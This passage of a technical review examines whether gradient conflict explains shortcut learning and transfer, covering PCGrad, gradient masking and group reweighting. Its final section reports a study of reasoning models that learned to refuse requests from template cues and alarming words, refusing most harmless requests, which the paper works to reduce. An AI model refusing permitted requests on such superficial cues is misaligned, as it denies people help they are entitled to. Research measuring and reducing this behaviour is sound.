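Earlier work on single tasks had associated all of these with worse performance on new data, but the cosine had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For distinguishing types of fish, the auxiliary tasks with the lowest cosine gave the highest test accuracy.

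Sharpness didn't explain transfer either. Training on all 20 tasks together clearly changed test accuracy on seven of them. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 8.8 percentage points on four tasks and rose by 3.5 to 3.9 on the other three, but the loss became sharper for all seven.

The measure of conflict depends partly on the number of tasks, because the summed gradient includes the target's own gradient. If all the tasks' gradients had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum would be 0.71 with two tasks and 0.22 with twenty (our calculation). A low cosine may therefore reflect the number of tasks more than any opposition between them. The number of tasks could explain part of the link with sharpness and could also hide a link with accuracy. Comparing auxiliary sets of the same size would separate its effect from that of conflict.

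When conflict is measured may also matter. Mueller and colleagues describe *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* as finding that conflict late in training was irrelevant to generalisation, while early conflict was partly correlated with transfer. None of this work shows whether the cosine can predict which of several otherwise identical runs will succeed, because Mueller and colleagues compared different sets of tasks, and Jiang and colleagues compared different batches at the same point in training.

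### Negative transfer with a cosine near zero

Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained networks to predict three properties of alloys from their composition: electrical resistivity (52,388 samples), hardness (800), and whether the alloy forms a glass-like structure (840). The table compares separate networks for each property with a joint network that also learned how strongly the tasks were related. R² is the share of variation the predictions explain, and recall is the share of glass-forming alloys the network identified.

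| Property | Separate training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Resistivity (R²) | 0.897 | 0.844 |
| Hardness (R²) | 0.832 | 0.694 |
| Glass formation (recall) | 61.7% | 72.2% |

The mean cosine between the resistivity and hardness gradients was −0.0002 ± 0.028. It was 0.002 for both pairs that included glass formation. These values are practically the same, but joint training made hardness predictions worse and helped identify more of the glass-forming alloys.

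Kang interprets the negative value as slight conflict, but it is less than a hundredth of its spread. The abstract also describes the gradients as misaligned by 66–75°. Those angles come from idealised formulas for the properties, not from the networks, and angles below 90° have positive cosines. Kang also cites the improvement in hardness predictions after removing conflicting gradient components, but that method changes more than the conflict.

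The mean cosine doesn't rule out conflict, however. By our calculation, a training batch of 32 samples contained an average of half a hardness sample. If the cosines came from such batches, most of the hardness gradients were computed from a single alloy, and the resulting noise pulls the cosine towards zero.

The balance of the data was a better guide. Kang repeated joint training with fewer resistivity samples:

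| Resistivity samples | Hardness R² |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.830 |
| 5,000 | 0.866 |
| 10,000 | 0.845 |
| 25,000 | 0.756 |
| 52,388 | 0.668 |

In another test, Kang trained the shared layers on resistivity alone, froze them and then trained only the hardness head. The R² for hardness was 0.860, compared with 0.868 for a network trained from scratch on hardness. Kang concludes that resistivity features don't help to predict hardness. But the result also shows that the same shared layers can support good predictions of both properties, so joint training failed to find such a solution. Training fails in a similar way when a network learns colour instead of digits.

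*TRINITY* (2026), by contrast, interprets near-zero cosines as a sign that conflict was negligible. The paper, which trains a model to find highlights in videos, reports that the gradient cosines between three task losses were negative early in training and then settled near zero.

The choice of examples may also matter. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) compared gradient cosines with empirical relationships between tasks that predict properties of molecules. The correlation was 0.94 when all the tasks used the same molecules, but it fell as the molecules were split into separate sets. When the sets don't overlap, the cosine reflects differences between the molecules as well as between the tasks.

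Most samples in the alloy data had a measurement for only one property, so the cosine between two tasks' gradients may reflect differences between the samples as well as between the tasks. Shortcut-consistent and anti-shortcut examples never overlap, so the cosine between their gradients may also reflect other differences between the two groups. With coloured digits, an experimenter could reduce this problem by using the same digit images for both groups and changing only the colours.

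### Transfer in language models

Work on language models gives another reason to doubt that the cosine between task gradients predicts outcomes. *A helps B while B hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) studies how fine-tuning on some tasks affects accuracy on others, and reports that training on one task can help a second task while training on the second hurts the first. The cosine can't represent this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

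To first order, a training step on task A changes task B's loss in proportion to the dot product of the two tasks' gradients, so the effect is the same in both directions. If training on A helps B but training on B hurts A, the difference must come from something the dot product omits, such as the path over many steps or the gap between training and test data.

Siboni and Rostami instead estimated how much each source task helps or hurts each target task, using hundreds of fine-tuning runs on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded predictions for new task mixtures before training on them, and the predictions had less than half the error of a baseline that ignored the mixture. Mixtures selected at one model size also beat training on all the source tasks at every other size tested. The choice of data therefore predicted transfer, but the method needs many training runs, and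 they did not report a comparison with gradient cosines.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* also distinguishes gradient alignment from successful joint training. It derives a positive cosine between task gradients in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores for its own answers, the scoring cancels the direction that the tasks share and leaves only a limited cosine. Yet according to the paper's title, the tasks conflict in supervised fine-tuning, where their gradients are more aligned. This is a theoretical argument, not a measured correlation between cosine and transfer.

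Some methods still use the sign of the cosine between gradients as a practical rule. *GTA* (2025), a text classification method, keeps only the reinforcement-learning part of the update when its gradient conflicts with the supervised gradient. Using the rule doesn't test whether the conflicts it detects would have harmed the final model.

### Why one step can miss the end result

A model with one weight shows how conflict can improve held-out performance. Suppose the training loss is (w − 3)², but the loss on new data is (w − 2)² because the training sample is small. Training starts at w = 0 and takes very small steps. The table shows our calculation of the effect of adding different auxiliary losses.

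| Auxiliary loss | Training stops | Cosine | Final w | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At convergence | – | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5w² | At convergence | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4w² | At convergence | −1 | 0.6 | 1.96 |
| None | Early | – | 2 | 0 |
| (w − 3)² | Early | +1 | 2.67 | 0.44 |

The losses 0.5w² and 4w² both conflict with the main loss as soon as w moves away from zero. Adding 0.5w² prevents overfitting, while adding 4w² keeps w too close to zero. The cosine is −1 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell helpful conflict from harmful conflict. In the last row, the auxiliary loss agrees perfectly with the main loss but doubles the speed of training, so w passes its best value before training stops and the held-out loss rises.

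In a real network, the gradients also change direction as the weights move, so the effect of a single step may not last. Jiang and colleagues encountered this when they used validation accuracy to decide how much influence an auxiliary task should have. Decisions based on short stretches of training sometimes failed to remove harmful updates. Longer stretches worked better up to a point, after which combining the separately trained models became riskier.

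The gap between training loss and held-out performance can be even wider for shortcuts. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, for example, the model memorised the training examples where the shortcut failed. Measuring gradients on held-out examples would reveal that the loss on such examples was still high, but the gradient cosine at one checkpoint couldn't show which rule the network would follow after thousands more steps.

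## Experiments that change the gradients during training

Changing the gradients during training can test whether gradient conflict affects which rule a network learns, but only if nothing else changes. Most interventions also change something else. For example, spectral decoupling changes the loss function, and raising the shortcut share changes the data.

### Removing the opposing component

The best-known method that targets conflict directly is PCGrad ("projecting conflicting gradients"), by Yu and colleagues. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative cosine, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

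g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²)·g₂,

which is the part of g₁ at right angles to g₂. It changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the two results. If the cosine is zero or positive, it leaves both gradients alone.

In the earlier example with r = 0.9, the groups' pushes along the shortcut and intended directions are (1, 0.1) and (−9, 0.9). Their weighted contributions, (0.9, 0.09) and (−0.9, 0.09), add up to a step of (0, 0.18). Projection changes the contributions to about (0.02, 0.18) and (−0.02, 0.18), which add up to (0, 0.36), so the step towards the intended feature is twice as long. This and the following calculations for PCGrad are ours.

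However, the direction of the step hasn't changed, so doubling the learning rate would have had the same effect. Whenever the two contributions are equally long, PCGrad just multiplies the ordinary step by one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1.98 here. It also lengthens steps in the wrong direction. With contributions of (1, −0.1) and (−9, −0.9), the network would move away from the intended feature twice as fast.

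Projection can't restart a run that has fully stalled. The pushes (1, 0.1) and (−9, −0.9) point in exactly opposite directions, so neither has a component perpendicular to the other, and PCGrad reduces both to zero. PCGrad can also cause a stall, because it does the same to opposite gradients of unequal size, where ordinary training would still update the weights.

Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the total loss or at a point where the cosine between the two losses' gradients is exactly −1. They argue that mini-batch noise makes an exact −1 unlikely in practice.

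Chou and Hoang trained one-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9 with AdamW. None of them recovered, and they ended close to this state. PCGrad would have roughly doubled both groups' contributions and hardly changed the direction of the step, and AdamW's rescaling cancels a constant doubling. PCGrad's projection would therefore probably not have helped these networks recover, although they ended with the strongest conflict of the six settings measured.

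### Projection as a change of weights

When two gradients conflict, PCGrad multiplies each of them by

1 + c × (length of the other gradient / length of this gradient),

where c is the size of the cosine without its minus sign. Both factors are positive, so each PCGrad step is also an ordinary step on a reweighted loss. The shorter gradient gains more weight.

Early in training, the shorter contribution usually comes from the anti-shortcut group, because it has few examples. In the two-weight model with k = 2 and r = 0.99, the groups' weights in the loss are 0.99 and 0.01. PCGrad's first step is the same as an ordinary step with group weights of about 1.00 and 0.60. It raises the digit weight to 0.80 and the colour weight to 0.39, compared with 0.5 and 0.98 in ordinary training. The model then classifies anti-shortcut images correctly by a small margin.

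The effect can reverse later in training. If the shortcut saturates and the shortcut-consistent contribution becomes a third as long as the anti-shortcut contribution, with a cosine of −0.98 between them, PCGrad multiplies the shortcut-consistent contribution by 3.9 and the anti-shortcut contribution by only 1.3.

With two groups and plain gradient descent, a control network with the same group weights and step lengths as PCGrad, but no projection, would take exactly the same steps. PCGrad therefore can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of group weights.

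With more than two tasks, PCGrad makes its projections in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that this order is important for PCGrad to work well, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of each gradient may therefore not always be the right idea.

### What projection achieved in multi-task learning

Yu and colleagues reported that one network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 simulated robot tasks in a smaller benchmark and about 70% of the 50 in a larger one, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. Separate networks eventually did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller benchmark and 15 million more on the larger one.

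The gains on images were smaller. On CIFAR-100, divided into 20 tasks, PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a stronger multi-task architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

An ablation tested whether PCGrad's gains come from the direction or the length of its steps. One variant used PCGrad's direction with the ordinary step length, and another used PCGrad's length with the ordinary direction. Both did worse than full PCGrad, and the variant that changed only the length did much worse. Longer steps alone therefore don't explain the gains. But PCGrad changes a step's direction only by changing the weights on the tasks' gradients, so the test doesn't show whether better weights would have been enough.

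Their theory doesn't settle this either. They show that a PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than an ordinary step when the conflict is strong, the curvature is sharp and the learning rate is at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the gradient. On a quadratic loss, an ordinary step of that size doesn't lower the loss (our derivation), so the comparison is with ordinary training at a learning rate that is already too high.

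Two comparisons from 2022, one by Kurin and colleagues and one by Xin and colleagues, found that training on a fixed weighted sum of the task losses, with well-chosen settings, matched gradient surgery, the family of methods that includes PCGrad. This is plausible given the algebra above, because PCGrad also follows a weighted sum of the task gradients, with weights that change at every step. The results suggest that these changes add little once the fixed weights and other settings are good. However, both comparisons concern separate tasks, and a fixed weight may work less well for a small anti-shortcut group that the network can memorise.

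### Keeping only what the groups agree on

A stricter approach discards every part of the update on which the groups' gradients conflict. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) divides the training data into environments, each of which may have its own shortcuts. The paper's example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with arrows showing the solutions and the other with handwritten answers. Learning to read the arrows helps with only one book, but learning chess helps with both.

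"Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary" (Parascandolo et al., 2020) argues that averaging gradients speeds up training but hides whether a pattern occurs in all environments or only in some. Its AND-mask keeps the average gradient for a weight if enough environments push that weight in the same direction, and otherwise sets it to zero. The threshold applies to the share of environments pushing one way minus the share pushing the other, so with ten environments and a threshold of 0.6, at least eight have to agree.

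If the two groups serve as environments, the mask solves the two-weight model. The groups' gradients always have opposite signs on the colour weight, so the mask keeps it at zero, and always have the same sign on the digit weight. But this works only because each weight affects only one feature. If we rotate the axes by 45° so that each weight affects both features, the earlier contributions (0.9, 0.09) and (−0.9, 0.09) become (0.70, −0.57) and (−0.57, 0.70). Their signs now differ on both weights, so the mask blocks the whole step, including the part that would have strengthened the intended feature (our calculation). PCGrad takes the same step whichever axes we use.

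The mask also can't remove a shortcut that works in every environment. For example, colour predicts the label in both of Arjovsky and colleagues' training sets. At the start of training, the gradients from both sets therefore increase the network's use of colour, and the mask keeps that update.

Parascandolo and colleagues report three main results:

- On an artificial task with a planted shortcut, the mask led to the intended rule where several established methods failed.
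- On CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, it stopped the network from fitting the training set.
- In a video game where the network learned by imitation, it improved performance on new levels.

The random-label result suggests another way the mask could work. Random labels follow no shared rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, memorising the exceptions allows a model to keep its shortcut. A mask that blocks memorisation could therefore favour the intended feature even if conflict between the features had no effect of its own.

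Masking also shortens the steps. Parascandolo and colleagues proved that when the environments' gradients are random, the expected squared length of the masked gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of environments, while that of the average gradient shrinks only in inverse proportion to that number. In their simulation with 3,000 weights, the masked gradient was always zero with more than 100 examples. They present the shorter steps as an advantage, but a comparison with ordinary training at the same learning rate therefore changes both the direction and the length of the steps. *SAND-mask* (2021) proposes a modified mask and lists ways the original fails.

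Shi and colleagues (2021) proposed a related method, Fish, which favours weights at which the gradients of different environments have a large dot product. A network can increase this dot product by learning the shortcut rather than the intended feature. In the two-weight model with k = 2, the dot product of the group gradients rises from −0.75 at the start of training to −0.05 once colour alone gives margins of 4 and −4, because the shortcut-consistent gradient has almost vanished (our calculation).

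### A comparison on four visual styles

In *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021), Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues compared gradient projection with gradient masking on the same data. They trained image classifiers on three domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and tested them on a fourth. In this setup, the shortcut is a cue that works only in the training domains.

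They first measured the cosine between the gradients of individual images from the same class. It was higher for two images from the same domain than for two from different domains. They interpret this as conflict between domains, although a lower cosine is not necessarily negative.

They then trained networks with PCGrad and with two masks that required all three domains to agree. Where the domains disagreed, one mask set the gradient to zero and the other replaced it with random noise. The table shows average accuracy on the unseen domain, over 20 runs for each choice of domain.

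| Dataset | Ordinary training | PCGrad | Mask with zeros | Mask with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 63.9% | 63.8% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| VLCS (photographs only) | 70.7% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 44.7% | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

PCGrad made almost no difference. Mansilla and colleagues suggest that projection changes too little because conflicts between domains are subtler than conflicts between tasks. Another possibility is that PCGrad mostly lengthened the steps, and Adam, the optimizer they used, cancelled that change. This would follow algebraically if the domains' gradients had similar lengths and similar cosines with one another.

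The masks improved results by one to two percentage points on the two datasets with varied styles. They didn't help on the dataset of photographs, and both were significantly worse than ordinary training on one of its four test domains. Since noise worked almost as well as zeros, the benefit seems to come from discarding the conflicting parts of the gradient, not from keeping the affected weights fixed.

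A control experiment on PACS tested whether masking would help regardless of what the domains disagreed about. In the control, all three batches in a step came from one randomly chosen domain, so the mask compared gradients from the same domain. On three of the four test domains, both masks did better when the batches came from different domains. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement between groups contains useful information. It isn't conclusive, because the control networks also saw only one domain per step. A closer control would use mixed batches and discard the same number of gradient entries at random.

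### Rebalancing the two groups

Another intervention changes only how much weight each group's gradient receives. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, began with a static version, which reduces the weight of shortcut-consistent examples once, based on group sizes. On coloured digits, accuracy on test images with balanced colours rose quickly and then declined.

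They explain the decline by tracking each group's gradient contribution. For a single example, this is 2 − 2p, the total size of the loss gradient at the network's outputs, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In ordinary training, the shortcut-consistent examples dominated the gradient at the start, and the network quickly learned the colour. Their lead shrank later, but by then the network was hard to correct. Static weights balanced the groups at first. The network then memorised the few anti-shortcut images, so their contribution fell and the shortcut-consistent images dominated again. Changing the static weight didn't prevent this.

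Their remedy, gradient alignment, recalculates the weight for every batch to keep the two groups' total contributions in a fixed ratio. The table shows its behavior at r = 0.98 with a one-to-one ratio. We chose the probabilities for illustration.

| State of the network | p, shortcut-consistent | p, anti-shortcut | Static weight | Dynamic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ten classes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
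| Relies on colour | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Has memorised the anti-shortcut images | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The weights apply to each shortcut-consistent image, and every anti-shortcut image has a weight of 1.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the true group labels. In the two Corrupted CIFAR-10 datasets, each class of photograph usually has its own type of corruption. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test sets at the best and last epochs.

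| Dataset and r | Static: best | Static: last | Dynamic: best | Dynamic: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.98 | 87.9% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first set, 0.98 | 48.9% | 45.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second set, 0.98 | 53.1% | 47.5% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Waterbirds, 0.95 | 86.0% | 78.8% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| CelebA, 0.99 | 90.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 91.8% |

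Dynamic weights were 1 to 4 percentage points better at the best epoch and 5 to 9 points better at the last one. Most of the advantage therefore comes from avoiding the late decline.

This supports the idea that the balance between the groups affects the solution, but it isn't evidence about conflict. Despite its name, gradient alignment doesn't measure or change the angle between the groups' gradients. Two groups can contribute equally at the outputs whether their gradients agree or conflict.

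Dynamic weights may also act as a form of early stopping. Once the network has memorised the anti-shortcut images, their contribution to the gradient is close to zero, and the method shrinks the other group's contribution to match. The whole gradient is then small, so the network stops changing before it can drift back to the shortcut. This explanation is ours, and it would hold less well for an optimiser that rescales its steps. Training with static weights, while lowering the learning rate on the schedule by which dynamic weights shrink the gradient, could test it.

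The method would also have no effect on a network that has stalled on the shortcut. In a two-class task, such a network assigns probability r to the label the shortcut predicts. By our calculation, each group's total error is then proportional to r(1 − r), so the groups already contribute equally and the dynamic weight is 1, as in ordinary training. The results come from networks that had balanced groups from the start, before they could stall.

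### Rebalancing without group labels

Group labels are often unavailable, so Zhao and colleagues also estimated which examples contradict the shortcut. They trained two deliberately biased networks, each on the examples it already classified confidently. If only one network was confident about an example, it may have memorised an exception to the shortcut, so they trained it to forget that example. They then scored each example by the two networks' average error over many epochs. On coloured digits, this score identified images that contradict the shortcut with an average precision of 98.8%, compared with 27.0% for an ordinary network. On CelebA, the figures were 67.6% and 13.3%.

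Gradient alignment did about as well with these estimated groups as with the true ones on most datasets. On the second Corrupted CIFAR-10 set at r = 0.99, it reached 50.0%, compared with 20.6% for ordinary training.

Results were weaker when the data contained two shortcuts. In one dataset, the colour on the left of the image matched the digit 99% of the time and the colour on the right matched it 95% of the time. Accuracy averaged 77.5% over the four combinations of matching and non-matching colours, but was 24.3% when neither colour matched the digit. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 72.0% and 16.0%, respectively.

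In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) added self-supervised tasks, which train the network on targets that need no human labels, to encourage it to learn a wider range of features. This makes the combined method less useful as a causal test, because the additional features may improve performance regardless of the balance between the groups.

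Changing the training set can also work, without modifying how gradients are computed or combined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* scores the difficulty of each example's shortcut and intended feature separately and uses the scores to select a small training set. It reports that ordinary training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%. Gradient balance may still play a role, because the selection changes which examples supply the gradients, but the result shows that gradient surgery isn't necessary to change the solution.

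### Shortcuts in the safety training of language models

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests can learn to do so from superficial cues. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied two of these cues in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. One is the template, the fixed text and markers placed around a user's request. The other is alarming words such as "exploit", which also appear in harmless questions. The intended feature is whether the user wants to do harm.

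Liu and colleagues trained models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each request and compares their rewards. Over the first 40 steps, reward rose quickly and the model became more dependent on the template. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence weakened, but the model increasingly refused harmless requests. After step 100, reward levelled off near its maximum and the training loss became very small. They call this last phase gradient starvation, and argue that the model was already getting nearly all the reward through shortcuts, which left little signal for learning to judge intent.

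Part of this argument follows from how GRPO works. An answer's reward affects the weights only if it differs from the average for that request, so if all the answers get the same reward, the reward-based part of the gradient is zero. With four answers per request, as in this study, and a simple pass-or-fail reward, a model that passes 95% of the time would get four passes on 81% of requests (our calculation), and those requests would add nothing to the reward-based gradient.

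The measurements are less direct, because the training curves show the size of the policy-gradient loss for the whole batch, not the gradients of separate groups of requests. This loss is also an unreliable guide to gradient size. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the positive and negative terms in the loss cancel when the model being trained is still the one that produced the answers. The loss can then be zero while the gradient is large (our derivation).

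Liu and colleagues explain how features compete using what they call a heuristic analysis, not a measurement. They model a linear predictor with a nearly constant shortcut and a highly variable intended feature. If the target is also nearly constant, as with standard refusals, the shortcut alone removes the error and learning stops. The analysis includes no requests that contradict the shortcut, so it covers starvation without conflict.

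Their remedy has three stages:

1. Hide one word or word fragment of a harmful request at a time, and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes.
2. Use the most influential words to write harmless requests, and add these to the training data with helpful answers.
3. Block the model's access to the template, and train it to give the same safe answers without it.

The second stage adds anti-shortcut examples, and the third adds a loss that makes the template less useful. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The template gap is how many percentage points the rate of successful defence against harmful requests falls when the template is removed.

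| Training | Defence with template | Template gap | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
| Harmless requests added | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| Template training added | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| Both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

Each addition mainly affected the shortcut it targeted. Adding harmless requests greatly reduced false refusals but left the model more dependent on the template than ordinary training did. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues paired 150 harmful requests with harmless ones that used the same alarming words. Ordinary GRPO refused 94.7% of the harmless requests, while the full method refused 32.7%. Both defended against at least 98% of the harmful ones.

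The full method also kept the policy-gradient loss larger throughout training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the method avoids starvation. But the added requests make the task harder for a model that relies on vocabulary, so its rewards vary more and it has more left to learn. The stronger signal could therefore be a result of the new data and not the reason the model improved. Separating the two explanations would require training models on the same mixture of requests and changing only the strength of the remaining signal.
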